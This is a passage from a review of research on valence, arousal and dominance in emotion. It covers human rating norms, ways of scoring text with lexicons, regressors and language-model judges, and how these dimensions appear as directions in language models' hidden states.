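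Warriner and colleagues also found that valence and dominance can shift together when different people rate the same word. Men generally rated words for weapons higher than women did on valence, arousal and dominance, most clearly for firearms and the bow. Perhaps people who are used to guns find them less unpleasant and easier to control. This would be a real link between the two feelings, which better instructions to raters would not remove.

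#### Did the raters understand the question?

Mohammad suspects that the raters in Warriner's earlier study did not properly understand the difference between dominance and valence. Some of that study's results are consistent with this. After checking the answers for quality, Warriner and colleagues kept 95 percent of the valence ratings but only 74 percent of the dominance ratings. Men's and women's average ratings correlated at 0.789 for valence and 0.593 for dominance.

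Confusion about dominance would raise its correlation with valence only if people rated pleasantness instead when they were unsure, and some may have done so. They are unlikely to have copied their own valence answers, because only 362 of the 1,827 raters rated more than one dimension. In the Glasgow study, every participant rated both valence and dominance, and the correlation was about the same.

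Other results suggest that the dominance ratings reflect more than pleasantness. Warriner and colleagues compared their ratings with earlier ratings of about 500 objects. How easily an object can be grasped correlated at 0.252 with dominance and 0.024 with valence, while colour correlated more with valence (0.401) than with dominance (0.081). Raters apparently felt more in control of things they could pick up, whether or not they liked them. This is hard to explain if they treated the dominance question as a second valence question.

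The dominance ratings of Warriner and colleagues and those in the Glasgow norms correlate at 0.69, which is more than their shared link with valence would predict. If valence were the only link between them, we would expect a correlation of roughly 0.45, the product of 0.717 (dominance and valence in one set), 0.93 (valence between the sets) and 0.68 (valence and dominance in the other). This estimate is rough, partly because the 0.68 is a rank correlation, but the gap is large. Both groups of raters seem to have picked up something about control that valence does not capture.

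#### Whose control?

The same calculation gives a very different answer for Mohammad's 2018 ratings. The product is 0.717 × 0.814 × 0.463 = 0.27, and the actual correlation with the dominance ratings of Warriner and colleagues is 0.326. The two sets of dominance ratings are therefore correlated only slightly more than valence alone would predict.

Different instructions are a likely reason that valence and dominance are less closely correlated in Mohammad's lexicon than in the ratings Warriner and colleagues collected. Warriner and colleagues asked how in control the reader felt, while Mohammad asked how much power a word suggests. "Earthquake" should score low on the first question and could score high on the second. The highest dominance scores in Mohammad's lexicon belong to "powerful", "leadership" and "success", and the lowest to "weak", "frail" and "empty". Success is pleasant and frailty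 is not, so the two ratings are still correlated.

Ratings of how in control people feel and ratings of how powerful a thing is agree slightly more than valence predicts. They would agree less if felt control were simply the opposite of the thing's power, as Mehrabian's account suggests. Because the extra agreement is slight, a direction in a language model that matches one set of dominance ratings may not match the other.

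Data cleaning may widen the difference. Warriner and colleagues reversed the ratings in the roughly 9 percent of sessions that correlated negatively with the average, and dropped sessions that barely correlated with it. One reason they gave was that people expect high numbers to go with positive answers. That could explain reversed ratings for valence, where 1 meant happy, but it is less convincing for dominance, where 9 already meant in control. Participants who rated the power of the thing a word named, rather than their own feelings, could have had their ratings reversed or dropped as mistakes.

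Mohammad's screening worked in the other direction. He fixed the answers to about 2 percent of the questions in advance and discarded all the work of raters who got more than a fifth of these wrong. This removes people who click at random, but also people who sincerely understand dominance differently. The remaining raters should therefore agree more with one another and with the researcher's own idea of dominance.

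#### Scales or choices?

Mohammad attributes the higher reliability of the 2018 ratings to best–worst choices, which avoid some problems with rating scales, such as people using only the middle numbers. But the comparison with Warriner and colleagues is uneven, because each word in Mohammad's lexicon took part in 48 judgments, while most of theirs received 18 to 30 ratings.

The 2025 version is better evidence about the method. Mohammad went back to a rating scale, with about eight answers per term, and the reliability of dominance rose to 0.96. The different terms may have helped, but scales can evidently produce consistent dominance ratings. Clear instructions and strict screening probably matter more than the choice between scales and best–worst questions. They may also explain much of the lower correlation with valence, but we can't tell from these studies alone because Mohammad changed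 the question, the raters and the method at once. A direct test would have the same people rate the same words by both methods, once for how in control they feel and once for how powerful the thing named is.

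## Why emotion is described by coordinates, and how text is scored on them

The usual alternative to coordinates is a list of labels, such as joy, anger and fear, from which a person or program picks the one that fits. The arguments for coordinates are that they show intensity, cover many emotions with few numbers, let researchers check models against human norms, and put different models on one scale. Each argument is partly right, but scoring text on the three dimensions is harder than they imply, because available methods measure valence well and arousal and dominance much less well.

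### The case for coordinates

Coordinates can show how strong an emotion is. Choudhury and colleagues give annoyed, angry and furious arousal scores of 0, 2.5 and 4 on their scale from −5 to 5. *REGARD* (Chetvergov, Evseev and colleagues, 2026) compared how 19 language models write about people, places and events from post-Soviet countries. Two of the models wrote descriptions of the 1988 Spitak earthquake in Armenia that would both be labelled "negative", but the descriptions differed in arousal. One focused on measured lessons about earthquake safety and scored 0.60, while the other focused on the suffering and scored 0.95.

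Emotion labels can have degrees too. *EmoBank* (Buechel and Hahn, 2017) used news headlines that people had rated from 0 to 100 on each of six emotions. Intensity is therefore a reason to avoid yes-or-no labels, but it doesn't justify choosing valence, arousal and dominance over ratings of individual emotions.

Three numbers can also describe emotions that are missing from a fixed list of categories. *Dimensional Emotion Detection from Categorical Emotion* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a therapist who recognises that a client feels neglected rather than simply sad. But different emotions can end up in the same place. When Choudhury and colleagues converted their scores into words such as "high" and "low", "devastated" and "embarrassed" were both described as very low valence, high arousal and low dominance.

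Buechel and Hahn measured this loss by predicting each headline's six emotion ratings from the headlines with the most similar VAD scores. The predictions correlated with the real ratings at 0.78 for joy and 0.74 for sadness, but only 0.36 for disgust and 0.17 for surprise. People also agreed less about disgust and surprise (0.45 and 0.36), which explains some of the weaker predictions but probably not all of the difference. For surprise, the missing information may be unpredictability, the fourth dimension that Fontaine and colleagues proposed.

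Disgust and anger overlap on valence and arousal, so *Revisiting Emotions Representation for Recognition in the Wild* (Cardia Neto, Ferrari and Berretti, 2026) adds dominance to tell them apart in photographs of faces. Because the photographs had no dominance scores, the paper estimates dominance from valence, arousal and the emotion label. The estimate contains no information beyond those three inputs, so it can't be used to test whether dominance is a separate dimension.

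Researchers can check a model's ratings against published human norms. *Fine-grained Affective Processing Capabilities Emerging from Large Language Models* (2023) reports that a model's ratings of 151 emotion words correlated with human ratings at 0.89 for valence, 0.66 for arousal and 0.68 for dominance. Some ratings differed sharply. For example, people rated "loved" slightly below neutral on dominance, while the model rated it near the top. In *Large Language Models are Highly Aligned with Human Ratings of Emotional Stimuli* (2025), GPT-4o's ratings of one set of pictures correlated with people's at 0.89 for valence and 0.81 for arousal, though its ratings were more uniform. Agreement on single words and pictures is only weak evidence that a model can rate paragraphs well, and a model may have seen the published norms during training.

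A common scale makes it easy to compare models. In REGARD, the models' average valence ranged from 0.61 to 0.76 and their average arousal from 0.34 to 0.58, so comparing valence alone would have missed the larger difference. But the scores depend heavily on the prompt, so comparisons between models are fair only if the prompts are the same. *VIBE* (Chetvergov, Evseev and colleagues, 2026), a larger benchmark from the same group, measured how far scores moved when the prompt changed. The type of change explained 14 percent of the variation in these shifts, and the choice of model 1 percent. One model's portrayal of the racing driver Ayrton Senna went from the bottom of the valence and dominance scales to the top when the researchers replaced a hostile situation with a breaking-news one.

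Buechel and Hahn also say that psychologists designed the dimensions to be independent, so results for one remain comparable even if a study leaves out another. This reason is much weaker, because valence and dominance are clearly not independent in word norms.

Park and colleagues' model treats valence, arousal and dominance as independent by multiplying their separate probabilities. Suppose it rates a sentence as equally likely to express joy or sadness. In the lexicon they used, joy is high on both valence and dominance, and sadness is low on both. Multiplying gives a one-in-four chance that the sentence has high valence and low dominance, although neither emotion has that combination.

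### Prompting with words and numbers

Coordinates can also be used to tell a model which emotion to express. Choudhury and colleagues had GPT-4 and LLaMA-3 write sentences that contained three given keywords and expressed one of 18 emotions. They specified the emotion as an English word, as VAD levels in words ("very high valence"), as VAD numbers, or as an emoji. About 200 participants then saw an emotion in one of these forms and chose the best of four sentences, one from each kind of prompt. If they chose at random, 25 percent of their choices would be sentences whose prompt used the form they saw.

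Participants who saw an emotion word picked the sentence from the word prompt 61.9 percent of the time for GPT-4 and 57.5 percent for LLaMA-3. For VAD levels in words, the figures were 52.0 and 31.2 percent, and VAD numbers did very poorly. GPT-4's sentences from emotion words also scored significantly higher than its sentences from numbers on a separate question about how well a sentence conveyed its emotion.

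We can't tell from the matching test whether the models or the participants had trouble with the numbers, because participants in that group also had to interpret them. The result for emotion words is easier to trust, since those participants knew what "anxious" means and still mostly preferred the sentence from the word prompt. VAD helped in a few cases. LLaMA-3 struggled to convey surprise and excitement when the prompt named them, but not when it used either form of VAD. An emotion word is therefore usually the better instruction, but these results don't show whether the scales are good for measuring text.

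### Three ways to score a text

The simplest method looks up each word's valence, arousal and dominance in a set of word norms, then averages each dimension over the text. This takes little compute and is easy to check, but it ignores context and word order. "The soldiers overpowered the villagers" and "The villagers overpowered the soldiers" get the same dominance score, although a different group is dominant in each.

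Another method is to train a regressor, a model that learns from scored texts to predict the scores of new ones. Buechel and Hahn built EmoBank partly for this purpose. It contains 10,062 sentences from sources such as news, blogs, fiction and letters. Five online raters scored each sentence for how the writer felt, and five for how an average reader would feel. These scores can differ. For example, a headline about Italy beating France at football may be neutral for the journalist but not for French readers.

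Buechel and Hahn deleted about a tenth of the ratings because they suspected cheating by raters who gave the lowest score on all three dimensions. The suspicion is reasonable, but the deletion also makes valence and dominance look slightly less correlated, since every deleted rating was low on both.

Park and colleagues trained the language model RoBERTa-Large on EmoBank, and its predictions correlated with the human scores at 0.829 for valence, 0.569 for arousal and 0.513 for dominance. Mendes and Martins (2023), in *Quantifying Valence and Arousal in Text with Multilingual Pre-trained Transformers*, reached correlations of about 0.80 for valence and 0.69 for arousal on a mixture of datasets, but left out dominance. A regressor can learn from context, including how "not" changes the meaning of "happy". But it gives one set of scores for the whole text, so it can't separately score how the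 text portrays the soldiers.

Researchers can answer that question by using a language model as a judge. They give it the text, a named target and a definition of each dimension, and ask for three numbers. In REGARD's instructions, for example, dominance is 0 for a target that seems powerless and 1 for one that shapes events.

Scores depend on whether a text is rated as a whole or for a named target. In VIBE, the same judge scored each text both ways. On a scale from 0 to 1, the two dominance scores differed by 0.170 on average, compared with 0.095 for valence and 0.091 for arousal. For one text about racism, valence and dominance both differed by 0.72, presumably because the tone of the text was much more positive than its view of racism.

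In *LLMs Capture Emotion Labels, Not Emotion Uncertainty*, Inoshita, Zhou and colleagues (2026) used four small language models as judges to score 2,000 EmoBank sentences. GPT-5.4-mini did best, and its scores correlated with the human scores at 0.669 for valence, 0.342 for arousal and 0.336 for dominance. These correlations are all lower than those for the regressor of Park and colleagues, although the two studies tested different selections of sentences. Larger judges may do better.

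In a related test with emotion labels, Inoshita and colleagues found that the models did well on emotions with obvious words, such as gratitude, and poorly on ones that depend on context, such as approval. They also found that a low average error can be misleading. Qwen3-8B had the smallest error on EmoBank but the weakest correlations on all three dimensions, because its scores stayed close to the middle of the scale.

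REGARD's judges also relied too much on wording. They gave a text about the 1992 elections in Tajikistan 0.10 for dominance, while people gave it 0.80. Apparently the judges based their score on the language of crisis, while people based theirs on the seizure of power that the text described.

### Where VIBE's judges disagree

For VIBE, six models each wrote a short evaluation of 2,613 targets, including politicians, countries, religions and wars, which produced 15,678 texts. The researchers rejected cheaper scoring methods because valence scores from word averages correlated at only about 0.60 with those of their main judge, and regressors could not score a named target.

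Their clearest argument for dominance is a comparison of the Khmer Rouge, the regime behind the Cambodian genocide, with the Rohingya, a persecuted minority from Myanmar. The scores are averages over texts from a separate run in which the models were asked only to describe each target.

| Target | Valence | Arousal | Dominance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Khmer Rouge | 0.00 | 0.93 | 0.97 |
| Rohingya | 0.00 | 0.75 | 0.00 |

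The feared group and the suffering group both have the lowest possible valence, but they differ in dominance. Chetvergov and colleagues also claim that a favourability score could not distinguish the two. This is doubtful, because in their own results the Rohingya scored 0.93 for favourability. The example is good evidence that valence alone doesn't distinguish cruelty from suffering, but a favourability score might have done so.

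GPT-4o-mini also scored 13,065 of the 15,678 texts as a check on the main judge. The two judges' scores correlated at 0.954 on valence, but only 0.418 on arousal and 0.573 on dominance.

This disagreement matters most when valence is neutral, because the other dimensions should add the most information there. The main judge rated 41 percent of neutral-valence texts as having high arousal or very high or low dominance. In a slightly different set, texts with neutral favourability, the share was 42 percent, but it fell to 0.7 percent (19 of 2,904 texts) when both judges had to agree.

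In that set, the second judge gave nearly every text a similar dominance score, and the two judges' dominance scores correlated at only 0.091. Chetvergov and colleagues suggest that dominance usually follows valence, and that judges make different assumptions when they can't infer dominance from valence. If so, some of the 0.573 correlation across all the texts comes from agreement about valence.

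Across 325 targets, the main judge's dominance scores correlated with the human ones at 0.863, but this doesn't resolve the problem because the annotators never rated dominance. They chose emotion labels, which the researchers converted into VAD scores, so choosing a pleasant label would usually also have produced a high dominance score. In REGARD, where people rated dominance directly with a slider, the correlation with the judges was 0.513.

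### How far people agree

Human raters disagree about arousal and dominance too. *Beyond Text* (Hu and Choi, 2026) studied IEMOCAP, a collection of 151 dialogues performed by actors, in which several people rated each utterance from 1 to 5. Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance, was 0.680 for valence, 0.304 for arousal and 0.271 for dominance.

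Hu and Choi's best model, a version of LLaMA that they trained on the dialogues, scored 0.782 for valence, 0.465 for arousal and 0.441 for dominance. Their measure works like a correlation but also penalises predictions with the wrong average or spread. They argue that noisy ratings limit how well any model can score. There must be some limit, but their model probably didn't reach it, because they cite a 2025 system by Awatef and colleagues that scored 0.736 for arousal and 0.604 for dominance on the same collection. That system learned from the sound of the recordings, which apparently carried information about arousal and dominance that was missing from the transcript and short descriptions of volume, pitch and speed given to Hu and Choi's model.

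Agreement on EmoBank is also low, according to *Is Sentiment Banana-Shaped?* (2026). Buechel and Hahn's figures overstate agreement because they compare each rater's scores with an average that includes those scores. For the reader's emotion, individual raters correlated with this average at 0.738 for valence, 0.595 for arousal and 0.570 for dominance. Five people answering at random would still correlate with their average at about 0.45 (1 divided by the square root of 5). *Sentence level estimation of psycholinguistic norms using joint multidimensional annotations* (2020) suggested poor human agreement as a reason for its poor estimates of dominance.

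| Who is compared | Measure | Valence | Arousal | Dominance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human raters, EmoBank | Alpha | 0.34 | 0.25 | 0.22 |
| Human raters, IEMOCAP | Alpha | 0.680 | 0.304 | 0.271 |
| Human raters, REGARD | Alpha | 0.527 | 0.284 | 0.207 |
| Two model judges, REGARD | Correlation | 0.887 | 0.461 | 0.675 |
| Two model judges, VIBE | Correlation | 0.954 | 0.418 | 0.573 |

The alphas can't be compared with the correlations, but valence has the highest value in every row. Agreement is lowest on dominance for human raters and on arousal for the model judges.

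### What noise does to a test of separation

Random errors make the dimensions look more separate than they are, as they do with the word norms. If we treat the agreement between VIBE's judges as reliability and reverse the earlier correction, a true correlation of 0.60 between arousal and dominance would appear as 0.60 × √(0.418 × 0.573) = 0.29, which a researcher might well take to mean that the two dimensions are nearly independent.

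Shared errors can instead make the correlation too high. A judge that gives all three scores after one reading might score diplomatic wording higher on both valence and dominance, and the scores would then be correlated even if the qualities themselves were not. A second judge may not reveal the problem, because it can make the same mistake. The measured correlation could therefore be too low or too high, and we can't tell which from the scores alone.

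Random error most affects residual dominance, the part of dominance that valence does not predict. Suppose dominance scores have a reliability of 0.573, so that 57 percent of their variance is real and 43 percent is noise. If they correlate at 0.60 with valence, valence accounts for 36 percent of the variance. Removing that 36 percent leaves the 21 percent that is real and the full 43 percent that is noise, so about two-thirds of the residual variance is noise.

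Averaging over many texts reduces random error. REGARD's two judges correlated at only 0.461 on the arousal of single texts, but they ranked the 19 models by average arousal in nearly the same order (rank correlation 0.93). Averages may therefore be good enough to compare models, or to compare one model before and after steering. Averaging doesn't remove errors that affect every text the same way, such as a judge's tendency to rate polite wording as pleasant.

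Uneven scoring can also hide the effect of steering on other dimensions. If steering along valence also slightly raises dominance, a scorer that is reliable for valence but noisy for dominance may detect only the change in valence. Finding no significant change in dominance is then weak evidence that dominance stayed the same, unless the researchers have shown that their scorer can detect a change that small when valence is held constant.

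## How valence and arousal are found in a model's hidden states

Besides scoring a model's text with judges and regressors, researchers can look for valence and arousal in its hidden states. One method is to find the directions along which the model's emotion vectors vary most, then check whether they match human ratings. Another is to start from the ratings and search for the directions that fit them best. Researchers have found valence with both methods in nearly every model so far. They find arousal less reliably, and how clearly it appears depends on which emotions they include, which layer they examine and who wrote the stories.

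### Finding the axes from stories

Sofroniew and colleagues used the first method on the 171 emotion vectors they had extracted from Claude Sonnet 4.5. The vectors came from 205,200 stories on 100 topics. The researchers read ten stories for each of 30 emotions to check that they conveyed the intended feeling.

To remove the patterns found in neutral text, they took enough principal components of that text's hidden states to account for half of the variation. For each of these components p, they subtracted the part of the emotion vector v that lies along it:

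cleaned vector = v − (v · p) p

Here v · p is the projection of v on p. Suppose a hidden state has three numbers and neutral text varies only in the third, so p is (0, 0, 1). An emotion vector of (3, 1, 2) has a projection of 2 on p, and subtracting 2 × (0, 0, 1) leaves (3, 1, 0). Sofroniew and colleagues found that their main results also held without this subtraction.

The researchers then found the principal components of the 171 cleaned vectors at a layer about two-thirds of the way through the model. The first component accounted for 26 percent of the variation and ran from fear and panic to joy and optimism. The second accounted for 15 percent, with "enthusiastic" and "outraged" towards one end and "nostalgic" and "fulfilled" towards the other.

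Ratings that Russell and Mehrabian published in 1977, which cover 45 of the 171 emotions, provide a test of whether the first two components correspond to valence and arousal. The first component correlated with rated valence at 0.81, and the second correlated with rated arousal at 0.66. Squaring these correlations shows that the first component accounts for 66 percent of the variation in rated valence, while the second accounts for only 44 percent of the variation in rated arousal. Together, the two components account for 41 percent of the variation among the model's emotion vectors, so more than half of that variation lies in other directions.

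Sofroniew and colleagues were not very surprised by the result, because they expected that even simple word embeddings might show a similar structure. Hollowell (2026) tested this in *Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model*, using Gemma 2 27B, an open model from Google. Hollowell had Claude write another 205,200 stories and repeated the method, which gave correlations of 0.72 for valence and 0.67 for arousal. Averaging the model's fixed word embeddings instead, without running any of its layers, gave 0.48 for valence and 0.18 for arousal. The words in the stories could therefore account for a good part of the valence result but little of the arousal result, which makes the arousal result better evidence of what the model computes.

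### Fitting the axes to ratings

Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Valence-Arousal Subspace in LLMs*, used the second method on Llama 3.1-8B and two Qwen3 models. They are a different team from Sun, Li and colleagues, who steered a model along all three dimensions. Their texts came from GoEmotions, a collection of Reddit comments that people labelled with 27 emotions or as neutral. They kept only comments with a single emotion label, and took the hidden state of each comment's last token rather than an average over many tokens. Their baseline was the neutral comments:

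emotion vector for e = (average hidden state over comments labelled e) − (average over neutral comments)

The choice of baseline doesn't affect the axes. Before looking for principal components, the researchers subtracted the average of the 27 vectors from each vector, which cancels out the neutral average.

They also asked each model to rate the 27 emotion labels for valence and arousal from −1 to 1, using three versions of the question and averaging the answers. Llama rated anger −0.67 for valence and 0.87 for arousal, for example. The researchers then used ridge regression to find the mix of the first k components that best predicts these ratings. Ridge regression chooses the weights β that make this quantity as small as possible:

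‖Zβ − y‖² + λ‖β‖²

Z is a table of the emotions' projections, with a row for each emotion and a column for each component. The list y contains the ratings for one dimension, with their average subtracted. The first term is the total squared error of the predictions. The second penalizes large weights, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The sum of the components, each multiplied by its weight, gives a direction in the space of hidden states, which the researchers scaled to length 1.

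In Llama 3.1-8B, positions along the fitted directions correlated with the model's own ratings at 0.97 for valence and 0.87 for arousal. The two Qwen3 models reached 0.96 and 0.97 for valence, and 0.79 and 0.81 for arousal. In Llama, the regression improved the correlation much more for arousal than for valence, because the first component alone had reached 0.89 for valence, while no single component exceeded 0.54 for arousal.

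#### Why 27 labels can flatter the fit

A regression with many components and few labels can closely fit even random ratings. With 26 components and no penalty, it would fit any 27 ratings perfectly. With ten, its predictions would typically have a correlation of about 0.62 with random ratings, because they would explain on average 10/26 of the variation by chance. The penalty reduces this effect, but Sun and colleagues give no value for k or λ, so we can't tell by how much. A fairer test would fit the axes to 26 labels, predict the rating of the remaining one, and repeat this for every label.

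Another problem for arousal is that GoEmotions has few calm emotions. Llama rated only sadness (−0.60) and disappointment (−0.47) below zero on arousal, and the average rating was 0.51. These two labels account for 58 percent of the variation in Llama's arousal ratings. A direction that only separated them from the other 25 emotions would correlate with the ratings at 0.79. Much of the 0.87 could therefore come from the difference between sad comments and everything else.

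Sun and colleagues also fitted the axes to human ratings from Mohammad's lexicon instead of the models' own ratings. The arousal correlation increased in all three models, to 0.95 in Llama. They reasonably take this as a sign that the models' ratings agree with people's, but the two arousal directions were not especially close. The cosine between them was at least 0.65 across layers and models, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle, so they could be up to 49 degrees apart. For valence, the cosine always exceeded 0.90, so the directions were at most 26 degrees apart. Quite different arousal directions can evidently fit the same few labels well.

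#### Testing the axes on single words

A stronger test uses words that the axes were not fitted on. Sun and colleagues projected Llama's hidden states for 44,728 English words onto the axes and compared the results with the human ratings in Mohammad's lexicon. At the best layers, the correlations were 0.71 for valence and 0.23 for arousal, which means the axes predict about half and 5 percent of the variation in the ratings, respectively.

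Sun and colleagues explain the low figure by saying that arousal depends on context, which an isolated word lacks. Hollowell's result for word embeddings gives this some support. But missing context can't be the whole explanation, because Mohammad's raters also saw the words without context and still agreed closely about their arousal. Either Llama represents arousal less clearly than people perceive it, or the axis derived from 27 labels points partly in the wrong direction.

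### Why the axes are at right angles

Both methods force the valence and arousal directions to be perpendicular. Principal components always are. Sun and colleagues fitted directions that mix several components and need not be perpendicular, then made them perpendicular with the Gram–Schmidt procedure, which subtracts from one direction the part that lies along the other. They do not report the angle before this step, which would have been more informative.

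The right angle can be misleading. Suppose a model stores valence along (1, 0) and arousal along (0.6, 0.8), which are only 53 degrees apart. Pleasant emotions have a valence of 3 and unpleasant ones −3, while lively emotions have an arousal of 1 and calm ones −1.

| Emotion | Valence | Arousal | Emotion vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joy | 3 | 1 | (3.6, 0.8) |
| Calm | 3 | −1 | (2.4, −0.8) |
| Anger | −3 | 1 | (−2.4, 0.8) |
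| Sadness | −3 | −1 | (−3.6, −0.8) |

The principal components of these vectors are close to (1, 0) and (0, 1), and they correlate with valence and arousal respectively at 0.98. Adding (0, 1) to a hidden state would raise arousal by 1.25 but also lower valence by 0.75, because in this model (0, 1) equals 1.25 × (0.6, 0.8) − 0.75 × (1, 0). A researcher who looked only at the components and their correlations would probably conclude, wrongly, that the model's valence and arousal axes are perpendicular.

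A more useful check is whether each component also correlates with the other rating. In Gemma 2 27B, Hollowell found that the first component correlated with rated arousal at only −0.13 and the second with rated valence at −0.02, so neither is simply a blend of valence and arousal. These correlations describe how 45 emotions are arranged, but only a steering experiment can show what happens when someone pushes the hidden states along one axis.

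### A circle or a V

When Sun and colleagues plotted Llama's 27 emotion vectors on the two fitted axes, the points formed a rough ring resembling Russell's circumplex. To measure how circular it was, they fitted a circle and divided the points' average distance from its centre by the standard deviation of those distances. A perfect ring would have no variation in distance, so its score would be infinite. Llama scored 4.08, Qwen3-8B 3.13 and Qwen3-14B 2.76.

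Points spread evenly over a filled disc would score about 2.83, so only Llama's emotions look clearly more like a ring than a disc. Llama's ratings may explain part of the ring, because it rated every emotion at least 0.3 away from neutral valence, and axes fitted to such ratings tend to leave the middle of the plot empty. The researchers acknowledge that the axes follow the model's ratings by construction, but point out that this does not guarantee a circle.

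Choi and Weber (2026), in *Latent Structure of Affective Representations in Large Language Models*, found a V instead. They asked Gemma-2-9B and Mistral-7B to choose an emotion for each of a set of GoEmotions comments, and kept the hidden states for correct answers. Only about 19 percent of Gemma's answers and 14 percent of Mistral's were correct, so the remaining comments probably expressed an obvious emotion. For each pair of emotions, they trained a classifier to tell the hidden states apart and used its accuracy as the distance between the emotions. They then turned these distances into a map using multidimensional scaling, which Russell had used on his students' groupings.

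On the map, neutral comments are near the point of the V, with pleasant emotions along one arm and unpleasant ones along the other. Human word ratings have a similar shape. Choi and Weber also found a V in brain recordings from 123 people watching emotional film clips, though they say this is not evidence that people and models encode emotion in the same way.

The circle and the V contradict each other less than they seem to. Calm emotions fill the lower half of a circle, and GoEmotions has few of them. Choi and Weber also placed the neutral comments on their map, while Sun and colleagues used them only as a baseline. With neutral at the bottom and few emotions near it, the rest look like the two arms of a V.

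#### Matching the map to human ratings

Choi and Weber compared their maps with the ANEW ratings of 17 emotions. They rotated and resized each map to fit the human ratings as closely as possible, then measured how much of the variation in the ratings it explained. To see what chance would produce, they shuffled the emotion labels 2,000 times and repeated the fitting each time. The match was statistically significant in 36 of Gemma's 42 layers and 17 of Mistral's 32, including all of Mistral's last 14. In LLaMA-3-70B-Instruct, a much larger model, it was significant in 34 of 80 layers.

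At the usual threshold of 5 percent, chance would produce about two significant layers in Gemma and Mistral and four in LLaMA, so the match is real. But the test combines valence and arousal in one figure, so a map that captured valence well and arousal poorly could still pass. These counts are therefore better evidence for valence than for arousal. The test also rotates the map to fit the ratings, so it cannot show whether valence and arousal are the model's own main axes.

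#### Is the map curved?

If emotions lie along a curve, straight-line distances will understate how far apart its ends are. Choi and Weber tested this with Isomap, a method that measures distance by adding up short steps between neighbouring points. They compared it with ordinary scaling on trustworthiness, a score from 0 to 1 for how well a map avoids putting distant points next to each other.

Isomap raised trustworthiness by a median of 0.161 in Gemma and 0.127 in Mistral when the map had only one dimension, but the differences were generally below 0.03 with two or more. This is probably because Isomap can unfold the V into a line from unpleasant through neutral to pleasant, which helps only when the map has no second dimension to show the bend. Straight directions therefore seem to be a good approximation in these models.

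Choi and Weber also steered LLaMA-3-70B-Instruct with the direction that their classifier used to separate joy from anger. Three people rated the resulting sentences for valence from 1 to 10. The average was 7.29 when steering towards joy and 1.08 when steering towards anger, which is strong evidence that the direction affects emotional tone. However, the sentences steered towards anger were barely coherent, and about 40 percent of their recognisable words were expletives. The researchers thought that steering in a straight line might move the hidden states off the curved path, so they tried steering through neutral first. This produced slightly more real words, but the raters did not find the text more coherent.

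#### How many dimensions are left over?

Valence and arousal account for only part of the differences between emotions in any of these models. The participation ratio measures how many dimensions share the variation. It is 1 if one dimension has all of it, and k if k dimensions share it equally. If one dimension has 90 percent and another 10 percent, the ratio is 1 / (0.9² + 0.1²), or about 1.2. Choi and Weber found a ratio of about 17 for Gemma and between 9 and 14 for Mistral.

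Their way of measuring distance probably inflates these figures. In Gemma, the classifiers' average accuracy exceeded 90 percent at every layer, so most pairs of emotions were almost equally far apart. If all 20 emotions were exactly equally far apart, the ratio would be 19 whatever the model represented. *The Geometry of Emotion Representations Across Scale, Depth, and Instruction Tuning* (Hollowell, 2026) reports lower ratios for emotion vectors, between 6.9 and 8.4 for 171 emotions in six versions of Gemma 2. Even the lowest is well above two, and dominance may account for part of the difference.

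### Do other models have the same axes?

The six versions of Gemma 2 cover three sizes, about 2, 9 and 27 billion parameters, each before and after instruction tuning, which trains a model to follow requests. Using the story method, Hollowell found correlations between 0.71 and 0.78 for valence and between 0.36 and 0.67 for arousal. The arousal correlation seemed to rise with model size, but it also depended on the layer. In the smallest untuned model, it rose from 0.50 at layer 17 to 0.66 at layer 18, an increase almost as large as the difference between the smallest and largest untuned models.

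van der Ben, Baur and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do Models Find Happiness?*, tested whether it matters who writes the stories. They used two small open models, Apertus-8B and Google's Gemma-4-E4B. Each model wrote nine stories for each of the 171 emotions, and each then read both sets of stories. The table gives the highest correlation at any layer between the first component and human valence ratings, and between the second component and human arousal ratings.

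| Model | Author of the stories | Valence | Arousal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus-8B | Apertus-8B | 0.72 | 0.21 |
| Apertus-8B | Gemma-4-E4B | 0.76 | 0.45 |
| Gemma-4-E4B | Apertus-8B | 0.79 | 0.20 |
| Gemma-4-E4B | Gemma-4-E4B | 0.83 | 0.43 |

The valence correlations were similar whichever model wrote the stories, but the arousal correlations were more than twice as high with Gemma's stories. Apertus also did better with Gemma's stories, so the difference is not due to each model understanding its own writing best. Van der Ben and colleagues suggest that Gemma's stories vary more in intensity and in physical signs of arousal, but they have not tested this. All the figures are somewhat inflated because they come from the best of 31 or 40 layers.

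The choice of layer matters for valence too. With Gemma-4-E4B's own stories, the valence correlation was 0.83 at layer 16 but 0.14 at layer 17, and it stayed low after that. It was 0.10 two-thirds of the way through the model, the depth Sofroniew and colleagues used for Claude. The overall arrangement of emotions changed little between these layers, so the model probably still represented valence after layer 16, but no longer along its first component. Apertus had the opposite pattern, with almost no correlation in the first half of the model and a strong one later.

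Vision-language models show a similar gap between valence and arousal. *Do Emotion Concepts Generalize Across Sources, Modalities, and Architectures in Vision-Language Models?* (2026) examined 21 sets of emotion vectors. The first component correlated above 0.8 with at least one set of human valence ratings in 14 of them, but the second component reached that level for arousal in only four. Each set of vectors covered just six emotions, so any single correlation could easily be high by chance, and the difference between 14 and four is more informative.

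### Why arousal is harder to find

Part of the difficulty is that no single component corresponds to arousal. In Gemma 2 27B, the first component explains 26.7 percent of the variation, the second 13.4 percent and the third 11.6 percent. Because the first explains about twice as much of the variation as the second, adding or removing a few emotions hardly changes its direction. The second and third are almost equal, so a small change in the data can rotate them or swap their order. Sofroniew and colleagues noticed that arousal in Claude was a mix of the second and third components, depending on the layer. In Gemma, Hollowell found that using both components raised the arousal correlation from 0.67 to 0.75.

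The number of emotions matters for the same reason. When Hollowell recalculated the components using random sets of 27 emotions, arousal shifted from the second component to another in about two-thirds of the sets, and its median correlation fell to 0.43. This probably explains why Sun and colleagues, who also used 27 emotions, found no single component that matched arousal well. A regression predicting arousal from several components of the full set of Gemma vectors reached 0.89, close to the 0.87 in Llama. Both models may therefore contain information about arousal, though such a regression can overstate how much.

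The correlations also depend on the layer. In Gemma 2 27B, valence correlated with the first component at around 0.5 in the early layers and above 0.7 in the later ones. Before layer 27 of 46, arousal usually matched the first or third component better than the second, and its correlation with the second changed sign from layer to layer. After that, arousal matched the second component best, with a peak correlation of 0.74 in layer 38. Hollowell's arousal correlation at the main layer was slightly higher than the one for Claude, but it depended so much on the layer and the set of emotions that Hollowell did not count arousal as replicated.

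## Dominance in models, and what remains of it once valence is removed

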